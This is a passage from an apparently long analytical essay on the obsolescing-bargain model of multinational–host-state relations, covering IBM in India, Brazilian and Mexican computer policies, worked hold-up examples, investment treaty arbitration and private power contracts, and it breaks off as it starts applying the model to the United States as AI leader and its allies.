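Kobrin and Vachani disagree less than they seem to, because Kobrin found that bargaining power does not shift to the host country by itself, while Vachani studied India, which passed a law to take it. Vachani also found that American companies kept a smaller ownership share than British and other European ones, although Kobrin had seen no reason to think nationality made a systematic difference. If Vachani's result holds outside India, Kobrin's sample of only American firms understates the power of multinationals, which strengthens Kobrin's conclusion.

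Ownership shares may still overstate what the host countries won. Lecraw found that companies did better with a high or low share of the equity than with a share in between. The more control they had over critical operations, the more successful they were. A company could sell most of its shares to local investors and still decide which products the factory made and whose designs it used.

### India and IBM

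In the late 1970s the computer industry spent a larger share of its revenue on research than any other manufacturing industry, and most bargaining theorists expected host countries to gain least there. In *Between dependency and autonomy*, Grieco (1982) found that India had nevertheless improved its bargaining position.

IBM dominated Indian computing in the 1960s and owned its Indian business outright. In 1973 India passed the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act, which required most foreign companies to cut their stakes in Indian subsidiaries to 40 percent. IBM offered other concessions but would not share ownership of its main business, partly because other governments might then have asked for the same. India would not make an exception, and IBM closed its Indian operations in 1978. A state company took over maintaining the machines IBM left behind.

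IBM's competitors stayed in India. The British firm ICL accepted a smaller share of its Indian company, and the American firm Burroughs formed a joint venture with the Tata group. In November 1977, as IBM prepared to leave, a Bombay newspaper reported that ICL had been asked to make 100 medium-sized computers.

Grieco attributes India's stronger position to changes abroad and at home. Integrated circuits had made small computers possible, and many new firms were selling these machines or their components. India could therefore do without IBM, as it could not have in 1966, when a government committee first drew up plans for electronics.

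The government had also learned to use these alternatives. Several agencies had shared responsibility for computers until 1971, when India set up an Electronics Commission and a Department of Electronics. M. G. K. Menon, who had run a leading research institute within the atomic energy programme, headed both and brought in senior staff from that programme. One of them led a unit that gathered and analysed information on the industry. The department took charge of computer imports, informally at first and with formal authority from 1975, so a foreign company could no longer look for a friendlier ministry.

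These institutions had critics at home, who attacked the department in 1977 and 1978 through newspaper articles and questions in parliament. One newspaper report included an accusation of "collusion". In March 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai announced a policy allowing wholly Indian firms to make small computers. Indian companies such as HCL and DCM became suppliers, which gave the country another alternative to the multinationals.

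India gained control over who could sell computers and on what terms. That control did not necessarily bring Indian users better or cheaper machines, and India lost the industry's leading firm by enforcing its ownership rule. Grieco also cautions that India was far from the weakest country a computer company might face. He thought the case justified a modest revision of bargaining theory, because some developing countries were learning to negotiate over high technology faster than theorists had expected.

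### Brazil's and Mexico's computer policies

Grieco later suggested that Brazil and Mexico could do what India had done. Beck tested this with interviews in both countries in 1987. He finished his study in 2012, late enough to see which gains had lasted.

In 1977 Brazil reserved its market for minicomputers and smaller machines for Brazilian-owned firms. It allowed them one round of licences for foreign minicomputer designs, after which they were supposed to develop their own. Foreign companies kept the market for large mainframes. The policy had wide support. The armed forces wanted it for national security, engineers wanted the jobs, and large banks were drawn to invest in the new companies. IBM tried to get ahead of the restrictions, and Data General, another American firm, asked Washington to help overturn them, but both failed.

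Brazilian firms' share of the market rose from 23 percent in 1979 to 55 percent in 1986, and employment in the industry doubled between 1981 and 1986 to 42,000. Several scholars took this as proof that a developing country could win favorable terms even in high technology. But the law kept competitors out, which made market share a poor measure of success. Except for bank automation equipment, Brazilian machines could not compete internationally. Smuggling grew, and large users complained of inflated prices and outdated technology.

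Brazil had designed its computer policy around minicomputers, but within ten years microcomputers were taking over their market, and the important advances were coming in chips and software. Intel and Microsoft, hardly known outside the United States in 1977, were setting the standards. Brazil now depended on foreign components and software instead of foreign computers. By the late 1980s its leading firms were giving up state protection to form joint ventures with multinationals that could supply money and technology. The government ended the market reserve in 1992.

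Beck doubts that officials could have foreseen any of this. Brazil and Mexico were able to bargain because the industry was changing rapidly, with new kinds of machine and new suppliers appearing before the old leaders had secured the market. Further change then took away that opportunity. He concludes that a government in such an industry needs the ability to revise its policy quickly more than it needs strength or foresight. That is hard when its policy has created protected firms with a stake in the old rules.

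Mexico asked for less and held out for a shorter time. Its 1981 guidelines allowed foreign ownership of companies making mainframes and minicomputers but capped it at 49 percent for those making microcomputers. Hewlett-Packard and Apple accepted minority stakes in joint ventures. IBM refused and got the US government to support it.

By then the policy had lost its backers. A new government took office in 1982, during a financial crisis, and cared more about exports and foreign investment than about Mexican ownership. The state was also the country's largest buyer of computers and wanted the best machines at the best price, but protected Mexican firms were selling old technology at 50 to 75 percent above international prices. In 1985 the government let IBM make microcomputers in a wholly owned subsidiary. Most of the other multinationals soon dissolved their joint ventures.

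In return, IBM promised a large investment and an export programme, and the other companies agreed to ambitious export targets. Mexico gave up shared ownership and became a base for computer exports, which improved its trade balance. Beck sees this as a real but limited achievement. It also owed a good deal to Mexico's location beside the world's largest computer market.

### When hosts gained on a technology leader

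In nearly every success, the host had something that several competing firms wanted and none was willing to leave to the others. Mexico got its 60 percent rule because Ford's competitors followed Ford. India could refuse IBM because ICL and Burroughs would stay. Rivalry did not guarantee success, since IBM held out in Mexico after others had accepted the terms, but without rivalry hosts got little from a leading firm.

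What the host government demanded mattered as much as its bargaining strength. Companies agreed fairly readily to build locally, employ local people and export, since they could do so without giving up control of their technology. They fought much harder over ownership. Ford and General Motors kept full ownership in Mexico, and IBM left India rather than share it. But not all firms refused, as Hewlett-Packard and Apple accepted minority stakes in Mexico. The firms with the strongest position at home were the least willing to compromise.

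The host government also had to be able to carry out its threat. Supporters of Brazil's computer policy stayed united for about ten years, whereas Mexico's ministries were divided in 1962 and its computer officials were isolated by 1985. Such divisions were especially damaging when the company's home government intervened, because that government could put pressure on cotton, credit or another interest that the officials in charge of the industry did not control.

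To make a gain last, the host also had to keep up with the next generation of the technology or find new suppliers of it. Neither Brazil nor Mexico managed to do so while protecting its market. Most of the firms that Mexico's policy had encouraged disappeared once the market opened. A few Brazilian companies survived, which Beck attributes mainly to good management. The policies left both countries with a large number of people who knew how to build and run computer systems, and many of them went on to work for the multinationals.

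## The hold-up problem worked through with numbers

From the late 1970s, economists encountered Vernon's problem in private contracts while studying why firms sometimes buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagined a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, a second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it. The first publisher can therefore claim to be short of money and cut the rate by almost $2,000 without losing the press. If there were no second publisher, it could cut the rate by $3,000, because moving the press elsewhere would bring the printer only $1,000 a day.

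The publisher can do this without a monopoly, even if dozens of other publishers wanted the press before the printer installed it. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes the same change, in which many parties bid at the outset but only a few can deal with each other afterwards, because the assets would lose value in any other use. The printer can also squeeze the publisher, since a newspaper can't wait a week for its pages. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can plan ahead and use printers anywhere in the country, generally do not.

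### A plant that nobody builds

Suppose a foreign company is considering a plant that would earn 40 a year, cost 10 a year to run and need another 16 a year to repay its capital. That would leave 14 a year for the company and the host country to share. If they could make a binding agreement in advance to split the 14 equally, the company would receive 23 a year after running costs (its 16 plus 7) and the host would receive 7.

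Once the plant exists, the company has spent the capital whether or not it stays. If the host reopens the terms, the two sides bargain over 40 minus 10, or 30. An equal split gives the company 15, less than the 16 it needs. A company that foresees this won't build the plant, and the host gets nothing instead of 7.

This is the hold-up problem, in which investors invest too little because they fear the host will reopen the terms after their costs are sunk. The host's later bargaining power hurts the host itself, because it cannot give up that power in advance.

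The result depends on how much the company can salvage and how well it bargains. If it could move or sell equipment worth 2 a year, its share would rise to 16 and it would just be willing to build. It would also build if it expected to win at least 54 percent of the 30. But a host that could run the plant alone and clear 10 a year would leave the company only 10. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) shows the hostage effect in a formal model of mining, where investing cuts the company's share of the revenue from half to less than half.

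Often the company builds something smaller. Suppose that investing 100 would bring in 200, while investing 25 would bring in 100. If the company expects to keep only half of the revenue, it would break even on the larger project and make a profit of 25 on the smaller one. It chooses the smaller project, although the larger one would have produced a total gain of 100 instead of 75.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, formalized this reasoning in a model with two dates. The parties invest at the first date and bargain at the second over decisions that their contract could not specify. They bargain efficiently, so all the loss comes from the first date, when each party invests according to the share it expects to get later. That share depends on who owns the assets, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

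Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant beside a coal mine. If the contract does not rule out coal with a high ash content, the mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal. The power company may foresee this and build halfway between several mines, even though it will pay more for transport. Or it can buy the mine, at the risk of discouraging the mine's manager from looking for improvements.

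A company cannot buy a sovereign state. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal add that a jointly owned company would not help either, because the host could still threaten to withdraw the company's right to operate. Choosing New York or London law does not solve the problem, because courts there cannot impose substantial penalties on the host.

Hart also mentions compensating the company in advance for its later loss of bargaining power. In the example, the host could contribute 1 of the 16 needed each year for capital. The company would then break even on its 15, and the host would net 14. This requires the host to have the money and to be able to check that the company invests what it promised.

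Protecting one side can also expose the other, because an exclusive promise to a supplier is itself a sunk commitment. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised machines. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. In Klein and colleagues' account, demand for closed cars then grew so fast that General Motors found the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

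### When a host keeps its word

Companies invest in countries whose governments they cannot take to court, despite the risk of hold-up, because the two sides usually expect to deal with each other again. A deal is self-enforcing when each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Klein and colleagues state the basic condition for private firms: a party tempted to cheat must expect the relationship's future profits to be worth more than the gain from cheating once.

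To compare the two, let δ be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received a year from now. Suppose the deal pays the host p every year, starting now, and that a seized asset would yield y in the first year. Each year after that it would keep a fraction g of the previous year's yield. The host keeps its word if

p/(1 − δ) ≥ y/(1 − δg)

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agreed payment of 10 a year is worth 100 to the host. A mine that would yield 30 a year forever after a seizure is worth 300 if seized, so the host seizes it. A plant might also yield 30 but depend on its owner for new technology, so that its yield would halve every year after a seizure. Seizing the plant is worth 30/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 55, which is less than 100, so the host honours the deal.

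The two assets are equally productive on the day of the seizure, but the host gains less from seizing the one that ages faster. This matters for data centres full of AI chips as well as for factories. The table shows that the faster an asset ages, the smaller the payment needed to keep the host from seizing it.

| Share of yield kept each year after seizure | Value of seizing | Smallest yearly payment that holds |
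|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (the mine) | 300 | 30 |
| 90 percent | 158 | 15.8 |
| 75 percent | 92 | 9.2 |
| 50 percent (the plant) | 55 | 5.5 |

The plant that nobody would build can now go ahead. It has 30 a year left after running costs and needs 16 for capital, which we assume includes the cost of keeping its technology up to date. The company can pay the host up to 14, which is enough if a seized plant would lose at least about 13 percent of its yield each year. If the host could run a mine just as well as the company, the payment would have to equal the mine's entire yield, so no self-enforcing deal could leave the company anything. Something else would have to make up the missing 200, such as the lenders and customers that Kennecott brought into its Chilean mine.

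The host's incentive to seize any asset depends on how much it could earn by running it itself. If the host could get only 8 a year out of the mine, seizing it would be worth 80 and the deal would hold. Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, finds that investment can continue only if the government's own technology is sufficiently inferior to the firm's. But a government with very poor technology can't make a strong threat to seize the asset, which limits its share. As the host learns to run the asset, its share of an existing deal rises, but learning too much can prevent future deals. The host's income can therefore be highest at an intermediate level of capability.

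The condition also depends on how the company would respond to a smaller breach. Instead of seizing the plant, the host could raise its take from 10 to 14, which would be worth 140 if the company accepted it. The company would still cover its capital costs and might well stay. If the take rose above 14, the company would lose money on every new machine, so its threat to let the plant run down would be credible. Fast ageing therefore protects the company much better against seizure than against demands for a larger take.

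Any such deal is harder to sustain in good years. Tomz and Wright (2008) note that an opportunistic government is most tempted to expropriate in a boom, when payments to investors are highest, though a desperate government may do so in a slump. If a boom raised the plant's starting yield to 60 and the host still received 10, seizure would be worth about 109 and the host would seize the plant. This fits the earlier evidence that mineral expropriations clustered in price booms. A deal is more likely to last if the host's payment rises with the plant's earnings than if the payment is fixed.

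Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal also describe how a bargain can become outdated without a boom. A poor country with bad roads and few trained workers has to offer generous terms to attract investment. As it develops, the same investment needs less encouragement, so the terms that were best for the country ten years ago are now too generous. In 1997 Mongolia passed what the US Geological Survey described as the most liberal mining law in the world, and in 2006 it introduced a windfall profits tax. Rising metal prices contributed to the change, so we cannot use Mongolia's case to separate the two explanations.

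### Paying the host later

Thomas and Worrall show that the company can usually do better by postponing the host's payments than by paying the same amount every year. If the host would lose everything still to come by breaking the deal, a promised payment deters a breach every year until the host receives it, but not afterwards. As the payments come closer, they are worth more to the host, so the company can safely invest more.

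In Thomas and Worrall's example, the best yearly investment is 100, which brings in 400 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Half of all years are good. The host cannot run the project alone, so seizing it would yield only that year's output. With a discount factor of 7/8, their formulas give the following schedule, in which each stage lasts until the next good year.

| Stage | Yearly investment | Output in a good year | Paid to host in a good year |
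|---|---|---|---|
| Until the first good year | 26 | 203 | 0 |
| Until the second | 43 | 261 | 0 |
| Until the third | 70 | 336 | 25 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 400 | 89 |

In the first good year, the host receives nothing and could seize 203, but it doesn't because the future payments are worth exactly 203 to it. The company starts small because seizing a larger output would be worth more to the host than the payments it could expect at that stage.

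The schedule suits the company, which in this example chooses the terms. At the start, the deal is worth 557 to the company and 181 to the host. The deal would also hold if the company invested the full 100 from the beginning and paid the host 89 in every good year, but it would then be worth 444 to the company and 356 to the host. The early underinvestment is therefore avoidable. It makes the company better off but lowers the two sides' combined value by 62. A host with more bargaining power at the outset could insist on full investment from the beginning.

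By the final stage, the company's expected future returns have fallen from 557 to 444 and the host's have risen from 181 to 356. Thomas and Worrall present this as an extension of the obsolescing bargain. An observer would see the host's position improve year after year, as Vernon predicted, even though neither side had broken a promise. A rising host share is therefore weak evidence of hold-up unless we also know what the two sides expected when they signed.

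Some real contracts look like this. The Andean Pact countries once required new foreign firms to sell 51 percent of their ownership over 15 to 20 years, and many governments offer tax holidays, which let a new investor pay little or no tax at first. But tax holidays have other explanations, such as a productive country offering one to show that it expects the investor to stay once taxes rise. Thomas and Worrall also cite a study of Jamaican bauxite in which tax revenue tended to move against the business cycle, whereas in their model payments to the host rise after good years. Opp's model can produce either early or late payments to the government.

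A company can also make the investment itself in stages. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms departed from the most efficient design so that they would always have something new to offer when officials pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages, and one executive said the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there. Staging works less well for an asset that never wears out, because after the last stage the company has nothing left to withhold and the host again compares 100 with 300.

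### Impatience and endings

All these deals depend on the parties putting enough weight on future payoffs. The host in the example honours its deal over the fast-ageing plant only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. At 0.5, the agreed 10 a year is worth 20 to the host, while seizing the plant is worth 40.

Few countries are that impatient, but a politician may be. Shotts (2015) gives politicians' short time horizons as one reason why the usual cures for hold-up work badly with governments. Suppose a president cares only about income received while in office and has an even chance of surviving the next four years. The chance of surviving each year is then about 84 percent, which reduces a discount factor of 0.9 to about 0.76, so the president seizes the plant. Delayed payment doesn't help much, because the president would have to wait for money that a successor may receive. If the company's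 discount factor is 0.9 and the host's is 0.7, a payment of 100 in five years costs the company 59 today but is worth only 17 to the host.

The company has to be patient too, because it may prefer to leave when the payments it promised fall due. Thomas and Worrall therefore limit the delay so that the company always expects at least to break even by staying. A host that accepts delayed payment from a company with no plans beyond the current project takes much the same risk as an investor who builds first and bargains afterwards.

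A known end date does more damage to the deal than impatience does. In the final year the host compares 10 with 30 and seizes the plant, however patient it is. The company foresees this and stops supplying technology the year before, which gives the host a reason to seize the plant then, and so on back to the first year. Klein and colleagues point out that the deal can survive if an outsider, such as an escrow agent, holds something of value until the end. It can also survive if the party tempted to cheat has a reputation it could use or sell elsewhere. An uncertain end does less damage, because each side may still have something to lose next year.

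The threat to leave for good also has to be believable. After a seizure, both sides could gain by starting again, and investors did return to Bolivia after earlier nationalisations, as Hajzler describes. The possibility of a fresh start makes the original deal harder to sustain. In a simple example from Thomas and Worrall, it raises the discount factor needed to support full investment from 0.5 to about 0.71.

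But a punishment no longer deters once it has been carried out. The Hickenlooper Amendment, a US law of 1962, required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property and did not take steps to compensate the owners within six months. The US used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised some American companies' oil distribution facilities. Sri Lanka, having already lost the aid, then nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities.

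## Open markets, treaties and arbitration, 1990 to 2021

By the 1990s most host governments were courting foreign companies instead of seizing them. Wint and Grosse (2009), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, treat this change as beyond dispute. Many scholars concluded that Vernon's model was no longer useful, and Eden and colleagues list their reasons. Few governments still screened foreign investment or attached conditions to it, so there was little bargaining over entry. The remaining bargaining was mostly local, as cities competed to offer investors the best incentives. In many case studies, companies had kept their original terms. Kobrin's results for manufacturing were similar.

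But competition between hosts does not explain why so few bargains were reopened. In the copper example, a company that could earn 40 elsewhere got 60 at entry, and its income fell to 45 once it had built the mine. If more countries open their mines and the company can earn 60 elsewhere, it gets 70 at entry, but its income still falls to 45 after it builds. Competition improves the opening terms but increases the later drop from 15 to 25. If hosts still didn't reopen these deals, either they must have restrained themselves to attract the next investor, or something outside the deal must have restrained them.

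The openness was also temporary, and governments later went back to screening foreign investment. *What caused the resurgence in FDI screening?* cites European Commission guidance from 2020 on protecting strategic assets from foreign buyers.

### Two tiers of bargaining

Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, adds an earlier tier of negotiation to Vernon's bargaining between company and host. In the first tier, the home and host governments agree on general rules for foreign investment, either directly or through international institutions. In the second, companies and hosts negotiate particular projects within those rules.

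Agreements between governments, the first tier of bargaining, can remove issues from the second tier, where a government bargains with a company. Mexico once required car makers to produce 60 percent of each car locally. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that took effect in 1995 forbid such local-content requirements, so Mexico would now have to negotiate with other governments before it could discuss the same rule with Ford.

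Such rules can also limit how far a bargain decays. Suppose the two governments have agreed on tax limits that leave the mining company at least 55 a year. The company still gets 60 at entry, but after it has sunk its costs, its share falls to 55 instead of 45. The host has as much bargaining power as it would without the limits, but it can use that power to take only 5 more a year instead of 15.

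Ramamurti expects the extent of opening to vary predictably between industries and between pairs of home and host countries. A host's bargaining power over the company may then matter less than its power over the company's home government. That was already true in Mexico in the early 1960s, when Japan got Nissan admitted by threatening to buy less Mexican cotton. Ramamurti adds the idea that such pressure is a regular stage of the bargain.

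### Repeated bargaining over policy

Eden and colleagues revise the model differently, in what they call the political bargaining model. They keep Vernon's three ingredients, which are each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumptions that the important bargain happens at entry and that it then decays. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, trade rules, technical standards and other matters that affect an industry. The winner of a round is the side that comes closer to its goals, which may have nothing to do with how much of a subsidiary the foreign parent owns.

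A government usually bargains with several companies, and a deal with one group limits what it can offer another. In Canada, the three big American car makers had built plants, gained good access to suppliers and customers, and become insiders. After Asian car makers arrived, the two groups competed for favourable treatment in further rounds of bargaining. Home governments can also take part. Foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program of the early 1980s by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

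A government and a company may have different goals that don't conflict. If the government wants a more competitive economy and the company wants skilled suppliers, both can gain from better technical colleges. Their negotiation will differ from a dispute over mining royalties, where any money one side gains comes from the other.

The model's breadth is also a weakness. It lets goals, resources, rivals, other governments and past agreements all affect the result, so it can accommodate almost any outcome, whereas Vernon made a prediction that could fail. Eden and colleagues keep the obsolescing bargain as a special case, "useful but rare". Writing in 2004, they already had doubts that the calm would last, because Russia and Venezuela had both acted against foreign companies within the past year. Vernon had predicted in 1998 that it would not.

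### Treaties that hold the host to its first promise

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, accept Vernon's account of the past but think host governments have since lost the power he described. Governments could once renegotiate a resource contract fairly easily if prices rose, if a discovery proved unexpectedly rich or if the original terms had been too generous. Investment agreements now protect investors against such renegotiation. A government therefore has to get its contract right at the start, including the terms for what happens if circumstances change.

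In a typical bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and no worse than local firms, and to compensate them for expropriation. They also agree in advance to arbitration, so an investor who thinks the host has broken these promises can bring a claim without asking its own government for help or relying on the host's courts. The main forum is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. ICSID's member states agree to enforce the sums its tribunals award as if their own courts had ordered payment, although state property abroad is often immune from seizure. A treaty that works can prevent underinvestment, because the investor no longer has to fear that the host will change the terms once it has invested.

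How much deterrence this provides depends on how much the host expects to pay. Take the mine from the hold-up example, where the deal was worth 100 to the host and seizure 300. The investor's 20 a year is worth 200. If e is the share of that loss which the host expects to pay in the end, it keeps its word when

100 ≥ 300 − 200e

This holds only if e is 1, because full and certain compensation takes back exactly what the host gained, and anything less leaves seizure profitable. The investor is better protected if the host would run the mine badly. A host that could clear only 25 a year instead of 30 would have 250 from seizure, so it would be deterred if it expected to pay at least 75 percent of the investor's loss. At 15 a year, 25 percent would be enough. A treaty therefore gives the least protection against hosts that have learned to run the asset themselves, unless they would lose something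 besides the award by breaking it, such as future investors.

The treaty also binds the host more than the investor. An investor can bring a claim against the host, but the host generally cannot bring one against the investor, who remains free to ask for better terms if business is poor. The advice to get the terms right at the start is hard to follow if, as Vernon argued, the host is weakest then. The host's best chance of good terms may be to ask for a share that rises with prices, which companies mind less than a higher flat tax because they pay more only when they can afford it.

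### Venezuela and Liberia

Venezuela needed foreign companies in the 1990s to develop the Orinoco belt, where the oil is so heavy that most refineries cannot use it without special treatment. Oil sold for about $20 a barrel when the companies signed, and the government agreed to charge a royalty of only 1 percent for the first years. By 2005 the price was above $60. If a barrel cost $12 to produce and treat, the margin on it would have risen from $8 to $48, and the royalty from 20 cents to 60 cents. Venezuela also collected income tax and owned part of each project, so its total gain was larger, but the royalty alone made the old terms look far too generous to the companies.

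The government raised the royalty to 16⅔ percent in 2004. In 2007 President Hugo Chávez ordered the projects to become joint ventures in which the state held at least 60 percent. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted the new terms. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took over their shares.

Both companies were American, and the United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela. But in 2005 and 2006 they had placed their Venezuelan holdings under Dutch subsidiaries, which let them bring claims under the Netherlands' treaty with Venezuela. ExxonMobil won $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of that award in 2017. ConocoPhillips claimed about $30 billion, and in March 2019 a tribunal awarded it $8.7 billion plus interest.

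The award came twelve years after the takeover and after Chávez's death in 2013. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a dollar due in twelve years is worth 28 cents today, although interest makes up for part of the delay. Collecting was also difficult. In a separate contract case, Venezuela's state oil company agreed in 2018 to pay ConocoPhillips about $2 billion, but stopped in 2019 after paying roughly $750 million.

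Sauvant and Wells are right that renegotiation had become far more expensive than in the 1970s, when Chile's lawyers could declare that Kennecott owed the country money and no tribunal could overrule them. But the treaty did not stop Venezuela from reopening its bargains, and four of the six companies accepted worse terms without completing arbitration.

Liberia reopened a contract at much lower cost. In August 2005 a transitional government, in office since the end of the civil war, agreed to let Mittal Steel revive an iron ore mine. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became president the following January and asked for new terms. The two sides agreed on them by the end of 2006. The original contract let Mittal set the price of ore sold within its own group, and therefore how much profit Liberia could tax. The revised contract tied the price to the market and kept the railway and port in state ownership.

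Mittal had invested little by then and shipped its first ore only in 2011. It could have left, so this does not clearly count as an obsolescing bargain. It probably stayed because it wanted the ore and preferred a contract that an elected government would defend. A host that expects a treaty to bind it to its promises later may do best to correct a bad deal in the months before construction.

### A growing number of claims

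Arbitration has become much more common since the model's early years. ICSID registered 38 cases from 1972 to 1996, 184 in the next ten years, 375 in the ten after that and 488 in the nine years to the end of 2025 (ICSID, 2026). The total had reached 1,118 by 30 June 2026, according to *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), a review of the centre's latest figures by the law firm HSF Kramer. ICSID handled a record 363 cases in the year to June. But new cases have levelled off, with 60 that year and 67 the year before, and the calendar year with the most new cases was 2021.

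These figures are mixed evidence for Sauvant and Wells. Investors have a remedy that Anaconda lacked, but every case begins with an investor who thinks a government has broken its promises, and there would be few cases if treaties reliably prevented that. Some of the growth in cases reflects the spread of treaties and of foreign investment, so the count can't show whether governments have become more or less likely to reopen a given deal.

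Claims are common in industries where costs are hard to recover. Oil, gas and mining account for 26 percent of all ICSID cases, and electric power and other energy for another 17 percent, compared with 7 percent for finance. In the year to June 2026, oil, gas and mining alone made up 43 percent of new cases.

Investors who sue often get nothing. Tribunals have upheld at least part of the claim in 49 percent of the cases they decided, and 55 percent of decided cases ended without damages. When tribunals awarded damages, about two-thirds of the awards were for half the amount claimed or less. HSF Kramer reports that investors did worse in the year to June 2026, with 37 percent of decided claims upheld at least in part and 70 percent ending without damages, though one year's results rest on few cases.

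None of these percentages measures e in the formula above, because investors have reason to claim too much, outright seizure is easier to prove than unfair regulation, and about a third of cases end in settlement or withdrawal. Still, a case takes almost four years on average, and a government considering a breach has good reason to expect to pay much less than the investor's full loss.

### Private power plants

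Private power plants are a good test of whether bargains kept decaying in the age of treaties, because they can't move and often have only one customer. In the 1990s many developing countries let private, usually foreign, companies build plants and sell the electricity to a state utility under contracts that could last 25 years or more. The value of new deals fell from almost $14 billion in 1998 to $3 billion in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis.

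Erik Woodhouse of Stanford University studied what became of these contracts, and his research led to *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* (Woodhouse, 2006). The study covered 35 projects in 13 countries, according to *The IPP Experience in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse, 2007). The table draws on his interim report, *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse, 2005), and his later summary of outcomes, *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse, 2006).

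| Place | What happened to the contracts | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Utility kept to the original terms | Good |
| Philippines | Government reopened 29 of 35 | Mostly good |
| Thailand | Government linked payments to the dollar after the 1997 crisis | Good |
| Poland | Government moved to cancel long-term contracts in 2004 | Good for one plant, bad for another |
| Tamil Nadu, India | Utility paid all five plants less than agreed from 2001 | Bad |
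| Argentina | Government converted payments from dollars to pesos in 2002 | Bad |

So governments did keep reopening bargains, including in infrastructure more generally. Global Infrastructure Hub's *Summary data analysis* found that 33 percent of the partnership projects it studied were renegotiated, on average 3.6 years after the financing was in place. A renegotiation does not necessarily mean that the host was exploiting sunk costs, as Woodhouse warns.

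His reason is how the contracts divided risk. A copper company sells on the world market and takes the loss if demand collapses. The power contracts usually required the utility to pay for a plant's capacity, often in dollars, whether or not anyone needed the electricity. If the local currency lost half its value, the utility's bill doubled just as its customers were using less power. Almost any shock therefore put pressure on the contract. Investors often asked for renegotiation themselves, and many considered it reasonable.

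The Philippines fits this account. The government paid throughout the crisis, even for plants producing no electricity, and then spent more than a year reviewing the contracts together. Investors made concessions but continued to rate the country highly. The large Pagbilao coal plant was expected to return 17.5 percent a year over its life and probably earned more. In Kenya, the Spanish-owned plant IberAfrica voluntarily cut its charges in 2002. It later won a new fifteen-year contract with a 50 percent lower capacity fee, and still expected to earn about 15 percent a year across the two contracts.

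Thailand and Argentina make a more revealing comparison. In both countries, a currency collapse undermined the finances of existing contracts. Thai contracts paid investors in baht, which no longer covered their dollar debts, so the government raised the payments. Argentina did the opposite and converted its infrastructure contracts to pesos, which led to almost thirty arbitration claims. Woodhouse notes that only one Thai project had both a signed contract and financing when the crisis struck. Thailand still needed the companies to build, whereas Argentina's plants were already running. The comparison proves little by itself, because Argentina's crisis was also political and very severe, but the difference is what Vernon's model predicts.

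Tamil Nadu is closer to a pure case of hold-up. Once all five of its private plants were running, the state electricity board announced a single price below what any of the contracts promised. The unpaid difference reached at least $150 million. But the board collected too little from its customers to cover the cost of the power, so it underpaid partly because it lacked the money.

Companies with the right partners did better. The owners of Kenya's Tsavo plant resisted official pressure to lower its price. Woodhouse partly credits the World Bank's private lending arm, which had a stake in the project. Kennecott had tried much the same defence in Chile.

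The oil nationalisations of the 2000s are stronger evidence for the old model, because oil companies carried the price risk and governments were under no comparable pressure to cut a bill. Bolivia rewrote its gas contracts in 2006. Ecuador took over Occidental's largest field there the same year, and Russia's Gazprom bought control of the Sakhalin-2 project from Shell, Mitsui and Mitsubishi after regulators threatened the project's permits. Prices were high, the wells and pipelines were in place, and the host governments needed these companies less than they had in the 1990s. Eden and colleagues' word "rare" seems too strong for oil, though it may suit most of manufacturing.

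### Bargains between governments

ICSID hears disputes between a state and a foreign investor, so one government cannot use it to hold another to a promise. The WTO hears cases between governments, and Eden and colleagues cite its rules as a new constraint on hosts. But the strongest states largely decide which tribunals can bind them. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019, and a losing government could then escape a binding result by appealing.

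The protection that Sauvant and Wells describe disappears where no tribunal binds the stronger government. A weaker government should still negotiate carefully before it commits anything, since a precise promise is at least more embarrassing to break, but it cannot rely on the stronger government to keep that promise. The two governments bargain in Ramamurti's first tier, and no higher tier sets the rules for them.

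The political bargaining model therefore matters most here. If either side can reopen the terms, the weaker government's security depends on what it can still offer or withhold in the next round, and on whether it can link issues, as Japan linked cars to cotton. Under that model, the obsolescing bargain is still a danger for whichever side has made investments it cannot recover and has nothing more that the other wants.

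## From firms and hosts to allies and an AI leader

In Vernon's model only the investor sinks costs, but the United States and its allies commit resources to each other. An ally can therefore be in the investor's exposed position in one deal and the host's position in another. The United States is the AI leader, the state whose firms hold the most capable AI. Its allies among the middle powers (the advanced economies other than the United States and China) deal with it through at least four kinds of commitment.

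| Commitment | Who sinks costs | Possible hostages | Who learns | Where Vernon's model predicts power will move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied firms build factories in the United States | The allied firms | The factories, and the subsidies or tariff relief that make them pay | American workers, suppliers and competitors | To the United States, unless the firms keep their next technology at home |
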